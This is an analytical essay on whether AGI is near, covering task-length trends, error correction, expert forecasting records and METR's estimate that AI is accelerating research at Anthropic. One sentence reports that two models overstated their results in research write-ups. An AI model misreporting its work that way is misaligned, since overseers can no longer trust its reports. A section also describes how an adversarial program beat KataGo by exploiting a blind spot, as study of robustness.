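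METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, could succeed half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes. The length of task that models could complete with that success rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, the length would reach about seven hours by December 2026, and the strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

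Most employers need a model to succeed more than half the time. If mistakes are equally likely at every moment, a model that completes 50% of eight-hour tasks will complete 90% of tasks that take about 73 minutes, and 99% of tasks that take about seven minutes. So a model can have a long time horizon and still need frequent checking. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes.

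The calculation changes if the agent can correct itself. Let e be the chance of a mistake at each step and c the share of mistakes that the agent notices and fixes before they do harm. The chance of finishing n steps is then

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

The table uses a 1% chance of a mistake at each step.

| Steps in the job | No self-correction | Fixes 90% of mistakes | Fixes 99% of mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
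| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | 0.005% | 37% |

An agent that fixes 90% of its mistakes can do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success, even though it is no better at any single step. People also rely on correcting their mistakes. Few office workers get every step right, but they reread an email before sending it and notice when a total looks odd.

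Self-correction works best when something outside the model checks the work, as a computer did for the Riemann proof. With such a check, errors don't compound in the usual way, no matter how long the job is.

Most jobs have no such checker, so the model has to judge its own work. The formula is then too optimistic because it treats mistakes as independent, when a model that misunderstood the instructions will check its result against the same misunderstanding. Greenblatt considers reliable self-checking and sample efficiency the two main things that AI does worse than people when learning from experience.

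It is also hard to train models for long jobs. Patel's example is preparing a small company's taxes, which means finding receipts on different websites, emailing people about missing ones and submitting the form. A model might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the job right, so each attempt takes a lot of computing time and gives little feedback. There is also no collection of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the internet. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would handle the taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week.

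Some long jobs are hard because they involve other people, rather than because they are long. Second Thoughts' early 2025 article *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* gives the example of planning a child's summer. The planner has to find out what the child likes, compare camps, fit hundreds of dates and age limits together, and know when to remind another parent who hasn't replied. The article also quotes the quip that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan a weekend trip to Boston.

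The first half of that has now happened. One reader, a mathematician, had objected that a person who proved the hypothesis would have to manage complexity, use good judgement and learn along the way, so such a proof would be evidence of those abilities. That seems right for mathematics, but it is less clear that the abilities carry over to the summer camps, where no computer can check a half-finished plan and a wrong guess about what another family wants may go unnoticed for weeks.

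The tasks AI systems can complete have grown too long to support the idea that small errors put a fixed ceiling on task length. There is still a difference between work that can be checked quickly and reliably and work that can't.

### Original research

Hassabis distinguishes between solving a problem and thinking of one worth solving. In January 2026 he said that AGI should be able to come up with "a breakthrough conjecture", and that systems which solved open mathematics problems were still far from this. He has since proposed a test he calls the Einstein Test. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes a version in which developers train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a version in which the system has only knowledge from before 1901 and the goal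 is to match Einstein's 1905 papers.

Either version would be a convincing demonstration, because the answer could not be in the training data. We would learn less from a failure. Much less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, so a system might fail because it learns inefficiently rather than because it lacks imagination. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. Hassabis answers that a human brain did it once, so a system with the full range of human abilities should be able to.

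Smaller discoveries are easier to test. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

This is some of the best evidence for a remaining obstacle, because the failure can't be explained by the lack of an automatic check. The models could try out a training method and measure whether it worked, much as a proof can be checked in mathematics. But unlike checking a proof, each test was expensive, and a few thousand dollars pays for only a limited number of training runs. The models had to predict which experiments were worth running, and they predicted badly or misread the results.

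Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores can't show how much they had improved at inventing one. The experiment also covered only one discovery, and the models might have done better on another.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. The agents could build and run experiments but fell short on whether those experiments established anything. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but this pattern fits the other evidence.

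Scaling would do little to improve judgement in research if that judgement requires practice that nobody can supply. A researcher may complete only a few dozen projects in a career, and it can take years to find out which ideas were good. No developer could gather and grade millions of such examples. On this view, original research is hard for current methods because feedback is slow and the methods need many examples to learn.

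Greenblatt nevertheless expects AI to fully automate AI research before it learns on the job as efficiently as the best people. AI research happens entirely on computers, and a system that can run many experiments in parallel may not need to choose each one well. That is plausible for questions that small, inexpensive experiments can settle. But Epoch AI's result suggests that models still waste too much of a limited budget, and budgets are always limited for the largest training runs.

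### Who thinks new ideas are needed?

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Several prominent researchers still expect it to fall short. Sutskever agrees with Patel that continual learning is a major bottleneck, and thinks the field has to return to research after five years of mostly scaling up. The table gives the latest views of those who have been specific about what is missing.

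| Who | Date | What is missing | Does it need new ideas? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeCun | October 2026 | Prediction of the physical world | Yes, world models |
| Hassabis | April 2026 | Continual learning, long-term reasoning, memory, consistency | Even odds |
| Patel | December 2025 | Learning on the job | Probably |
| Bouchard | November 2025 | Fast learning, learning from video, generalisation | Yes |
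| Amodei | August 2025 | Continual learning | Perhaps not, since it may be easier than it seems |
| Greenblatt | June 2025 | Reliable self-checking, sample efficiency | Probably not, since both are improving |

Hassabis has changed his view the most. In January 2026 he leaned towards thinking that AGI needed one or two more big breakthroughs. That April, in the Y Combinator interview *How to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he said that continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory were still unsolved and that AGI would need all of them. According to The AI Corner, he saw a 50/50 chance that this would take new ideas, and could not imagine that existing methods would be a dead end. By October he expected AGI in two to three years, and 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) attributes his confidence partly to progress in agents.

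Someone can forecast AGI soon and still list unsolved problems if they expect those problems to be solved quickly, as happened with reasoning models. The forecast would be more persuasive if Hassabis had said which of the listed problems had become easier since April.

Patel doubts that the laboratories themselves expect a quick solution. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in paying to teach them Excel now, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. But a company can profit from a model that uses Excel this year even if next year's model could have taught itself. The *AI 2027* co-author also expects the skills that laboratories are teaching now, especially programming, to speed up the search for continual learning. The co-author gave even odds of a solution by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. That forecast assumes that AI will be doing much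 of the research by then, but models' results in original research are so far among their weakest.

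## What does a shrinking list say about how near AGI is?

Some people expect the remaining obstacles to fall because so many others have. The argument goes like this:

1. AI systems have gained many abilities that critics said current methods could not reach.
2. The abilities still missing resemble the ones AI has gained.
3. So AI will probably gain the missing ones too.

The record supports the first step, but most of the obstacles fell to new methods and not to scale alone, so the argument is about what AI researchers will achieve rather than what today's methods will do with more compute. The second step is much harder to check. The conclusion also has no date, and it is a forecast of AGI only if the list of missing abilities is complete.

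### What a record of eight out of ten is worth

Suppose critics named ten obstacles long enough ago for us to judge them, and eight fell within ten years. Five newer obstacles still stand. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next one will fall within its own ten years. If s of n past cases were successes, then

P(next success) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

which here is 9/12, or 75%. The rule assumes that before seeing any cases, we thought every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. The answer is a little below 80% because ten cases are too few to rule out a lower rate.

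If AGI requires all five abilities and each has an independent 75% chance, the chance of getting them all in time is 0.75⁵, or 24%. But the chances aren't really independent, because all five depend on the same unknown rate. If one of the new obstacles falls, the rate is probably high, and the estimate for the next one rises to 10/13. The chance for all five is then

9/12 × 10/13 × 11/14 × 12/15 × 13/16 = 29%

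So a record of eight out of ten leaves a 71% chance that at least one of the five will outlast its ten years. That obstacle might still fall in year eleven, or turn out not to matter for AGI. But the common remark that these obstacles always fall supports less than it seems to. Even if every past obstacle had fallen, it would take 44 of them for the rule to give a 90% chance that the next five all fall in time.

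### Did the easily tested obstacles fall first?

The new obstacles may be what was left after the easy ones fell, but the calculation treats them as a sample from the same pool as the old ones. Chess, Go, grid puzzles and mathematical proofs are easy to train for because they all have exact scores or checkable answers, which learning a job over six months does not have.

In the made-up example, suppose the eight obstacles that fell all had an automatic test that was easy to run, while the two that survived had none. If the five new ones also have none, the relevant record is zero out of two. Laplace's rule then gives a 25% chance that the next one falls and a 1.8% chance that all five do. The same ten cases therefore put the chance of all five falling at either 29% or about 2%, depending on whether we think the new obstacles resemble all ten or just the two that survived.

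Some evidence suggests that the difference matters. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast on AI, many people hoped in early 2025 that training on mathematics and code would carry over to messier work. Reasoning models got much better at mathematics, code and logic, but they still couldn't book a flight or organise an event. Models later got better at working on their own, which 80,000 Hours credits to training on that kind of work rather than to carry-over from mathematics.

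But that history also suggests that developers can often turn a messy job into one a model can practise, by building a simulated office or paying experts to grade the results. Building the missing test takes time and money, but it is possible. Common sense is another counterexample, since it never had a good test and models acquired much of it anyway, mostly from predicting text. The true odds for the five are therefore probably well above 2%, but 29% looks too high for abilities that each need their own practice material.

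Selection also affects which claims people remember. A confident prediction that a machine later refuted makes a better story than one that held up, so anyone who counts from the famous cases will overestimate the share that fell.

### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

A system can also pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Go looked like one of the most secure successes until Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a freely available program much stronger than any human. They trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

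This opponent loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late to save the stones. People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the team, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo without computer help during play.

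In 2024 Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added positions that showed the trap to its training. A newly trained attacker still won 91% of its games.
- The team alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them. The last attacker won 81%.
- The team replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was to blame. The attacker won 78%.

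Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. This is surprising because such a flaw should be easy to fix in Go, where the rules are exact and practice games take little effort to produce.

The comparison with people is arguably unfair. Nobody can play millions of practice games against a frozen copy of a human champion, so we don't know what blind spots such a search would find. Most work also doesn't involve an opponent looking for blind spots. But a person who lost a large ring of stones twice would start watching for that attack, while KataGo can't learn from a loss until someone retrains it. The blind spot is partly an example of the missing ability to keep learning.

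The result shows that the Go roadblock has only partly fallen. Programs can beat the best players at ordinary Go, but they can still lose to an opponent who studies them. If closer inspection removed two of the eight successes in the made-up record, the chance that the next obstacle falls would drop from 75% to 58%, and the chance that all five fall would drop from 29% to 11%.

### Obstacles nobody has named

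The list may also be too short, because some obstacles become visible only after AI overcomes earlier ones. In 2018, hardly anyone complained that language models didn't retain what a colleague had told them the week before, because those models couldn't do office work at all. Patel raised the problem in 2025, once models were good enough to be worth teaching.

With the made-up record of eight out of ten, the chance that m obstacles all fall in time is

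990 / [(9 + m)(10 + m)(11 + m)]

This gives a 29% chance for the five named obstacles, 20% if there are also two unnamed ones, and 12% if there are also five. The chance drops fairly slowly because, if the first five obstacles fall, the others are probably easier to overcome too. Unnamed obstacles therefore weaken the argument but don't defeat it, unless there are a great many of them.

A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by using measures that don't depend on anyone's list, such as the length of the jobs AI can finish or the share of a company's work it does. An obstacle that nobody had thought of would still slow progress on these measures. The list could also be too long, because AI may not need some human abilities. It already writes good code, for example, even though it needs more examples to learn from than a programmer does.

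### How well experts dated earlier milestones

Researchers' past forecasts are a more direct test of whether anyone can judge how far away an ability is. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about 32 tasks. The table shows some of the tasks whose outcomes are fairly clear. Each forecast is the year by which the typical respondent gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do the task.

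| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Playing poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 |
| Beating the best StarCraft II players from video of the screen | 2022 | No known success by then |
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No known success by then |
| Writing simple Python programs | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did this in 2021 |
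| Writing a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Language models could do this by about 2023 |
| Matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | A DeepSeek model scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 exam in 2025; the best student had 90 |
| Choosing and proving theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 | By 2026 AI had proved famous conjectures, but people had chosen them |

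The Putnam forecast was 25 years too late, while the laundry forecast was too early. The respondents also got the order wrong, expecting a robot to fold laundry 28 years before a machine matched the best Putnam students. These tasks aren't a random sample of the 32, so they don't give an average error, but they suggest that an expert's opinion about which of today's obstacles is hardest deserves little confidence.

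Forecasts for AI as a whole have been unstable too. In the 2023 round of Grace's survey, still the latest large one in early 2026, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND, 2026).

The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. The median answer was 2116, down from 2164 the year before. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the extra time needed for deployment, but Grace's team had told respondents to consider what was feasible, not what businesses would adopt. An occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks, so a gap of 69 years between two similar questions is hard to justify. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view, and the median date is probably a poor guide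 to when AGI will come.

### What is two years away?

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI safety, described asking a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and the other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas.

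Yudkowsky concluded that even leading researchers don't know what is two years away, so their failure to see AGI coming would be weak evidence that it is distant. The anecdote shows how few things the panel would rule out, and someone who can't name a modest task that AI will fail at in two years shouldn't be confident that AGI is thirty years away. It doesn't quite show that the panel was wrong, because the Winograd prediction held for its two years. The margin was small, since a system reached 90% in November 2019, 25 months after the essay came out.

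In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling would achieve AGI. The question was only whether current approaches would be enough, so the answers don't indicate how soon the respondents expected a better one. The survey is nevertheless often cited as evidence that AGI is distant.

### A list as a forecasting question

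The forecasting site Metaculus has turned a list of obstacles into a question. Its "weakly general AI" will have arrived when a single system can do all of the following:

- pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person
- score at least 90% on a difficult set of Winograd schemas
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from pictures of the pages
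- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

When the question opened in 2020, this was a reasonable list of things no single system could do. In hindsight it is a poor definition of general intelligence, because a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to hold down an ordinary job. Even the designers of the Winograd challenge no longer think it measures common sense. The question also can't resolve until a system meets the last condition, so the date may depend on whether anyone tests a system on a forty-year-old video game under the question's rules.

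Metaculus also has a stricter question, which among other things requires the system to assemble a model car from a kit. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts on the two questions went from about 50 years away to about five. But they didn't move steadily. 80,000 Hours reports that the forecast date for the stricter question slipped from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later.

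Over the same year, the list of obstacles got shorter. GPT-5 matched a conventional planning program, and GPT-5.2 solved more than half of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yet forecasters pushed back their dates for AGI, because they had learned how much computing power the progress took. By 80,000 Hours' account, more than two thirds of the gain from reasoning models came from letting them think for longer, and the world didn't have enough chips to increase thinking time another hundredfold. The fall of one obstacle can therefore be a poor guide to how soon the next will fall.

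### If AGI needs a new idea

Many sceptics infer from a missing breakthrough that AGI must be far off. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that this doesn't follow. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has gone on for t years will probably go on for about t more. The chance that it ends within the next s years is

P = s / (s + t)

The Transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before he wrote. If AGI needs one more idea as big as the Transformer, the rule gives a 25% chance of finding it within three years and a 50% chance within nine. If AGI needs an idea as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in a little over five years.

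The rule uses no information about AI except two dates, so its estimate is only weak evidence. It also estimates the wait for any sufficiently big idea, which may not be the one AGI still needs. But the calculation does show that AGI could require new ideas and still have a substantial chance of arriving in the early 2030s.

A new idea could also spread faster than the last one did. Getting from the Transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but Alexander says most of that time went into scaling up. The data centres now exist, so a laboratory could try a promising method at full scale almost at once. *Foom & Doom 1* takes the human brain as proof that a better way of learning exists, and argues that the new method would need very little training compute. If so, the delay after the discovery could be even shorter, though nobody knows how to build such a system.

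The wait for the idea itself may shrink if AI does part of the research. Suppose a breakthrough would take ten years at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace and nothing else changes, it takes five. If the pace starts at double and then doubles again every year, it takes about two years and two months.

That last figure depends on AI speeding up all of the work. If AI can't speed up half of it, such as a few people slowly forming a new idea or a long experiment that has to run its course, that half alone still takes five years. So it matters a lot which parts of research AI is speeding up now, if any.

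### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. They estimated the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

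The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

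METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling is a larger claim than it sounds. Progress comes from both physical compute and better methods, and compute isn't growing any faster, so better methods have to provide all of the speedup.

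The growth rates from the *International AI Safety Report* illustrate this. If physical compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 6×, effective compute grows 30×. Progress at double the pace would mean 30² = 900× a year. With physical compute still growing 5×, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 180. On a logarithmic scale, methods would then be improving 2.9 times as fast as before.

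Better methods in turn need both researchers and chips for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

rate of improvement ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, a 2.9-fold increase requires 2.9², or about 8.4, times as much labour. Her range at this step is 4 to 9 times. She then raises her estimate to around 10, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. That would be like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which fits.

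The agreement is less impressive than it looks because it depends on the square root, which is an assumption. If labour counted for a quarter and experiments for three quarters, the same doubling would require about 70 times as much labour, which would be hard to believe and a reason to doubt the doubling. People's reports of their own productivity are also unreliable.

Kwa (2026) reached a lower figure from different data. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, a smaller gain because coding is only part of research. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

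### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

METR's report led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts sharply. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, close to the result of crediting AI with 80% of METR's measured increase (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72).

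They forecast two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which will have arrived when a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They all now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The second is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task, which is a higher standard than AGI. They give this a 35–65% chance of happening before 2028. The table shows forecasts for the superhuman researcher from several of their methods.

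| Method | Predicted date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that match the 1.7× estimate | February 2027 |

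The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. They rely heavily on data from one company for a single year, so if METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early. The full model gives a later date when it must also match a slower speed-up in May.

In its typical case, the full model assumes that by September 2026 AI was already as good as a median researcher at choosing experiments. Epoch AI's test a month later calls this into question, because models that tried to match a recent human training method fell far short. The assumption could still be true of the stronger models that Anthropic hasn't released, but nobody outside the company can tell.

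The group's scenario was too optimistic about 2025, but by much less than the 2016 survey was too pessimistic about mathematics. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress that year ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%.

Their forecasts also move a lot. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's date for AI that a company would value above all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred in November. A result that unlikely is a reason to doubt the model, the new estimate, or both. The group blamed the model but hadn't yet worked out where it went wrong.

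### Google DeepMind's report of no speed-up

By contrast, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind said in October 2026 it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

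Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this within weeks. In an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article uses the term loosely, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could help with all of that without speeding up overall progress.

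80,000 Hours had explained earlier how this could happen. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep the same pace. AI that writes 90% of the code may supply only that extra effort. If so, AI was already making a large difference at DeepMind, because progress would have slowed without it.

The two companies may also differ. Anthropic may use AI more heavily in research, or its index may include more of the tasks that AI has recently mastered. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with such a difference, though METR offers other explanations, including that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities.

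Evidence from public models is inconclusive. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump when Mythos was released, with the pace of progress otherwise unchanged. Steady acceleration appears only when the models Anthropic has kept internal are included. Progress can also speed up without automated research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models, which people invented.

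METR's estimate is better evidence about Anthropic than DeepMind's statement is about the whole field, because METR is an outside group that had access to internal data. So some acceleration at Anthropic is more likely than none, but its size is very uncertain. Even a doubling there wouldn't mean every laboratory had doubled its pace.

METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, the kind AI was already best at. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. So the doubling could be real even if continual learning and physical skill are improving no faster than before.

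Faster research could still help with those abilities indirectly by producing the methods they need, but that depends on whether AI can do the difficult parts of the research. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers reported early signs that this might soon change. Until it does, people must still come up with most of the ideas, and the shorter delays in the worked example apply only to the rest of the work.
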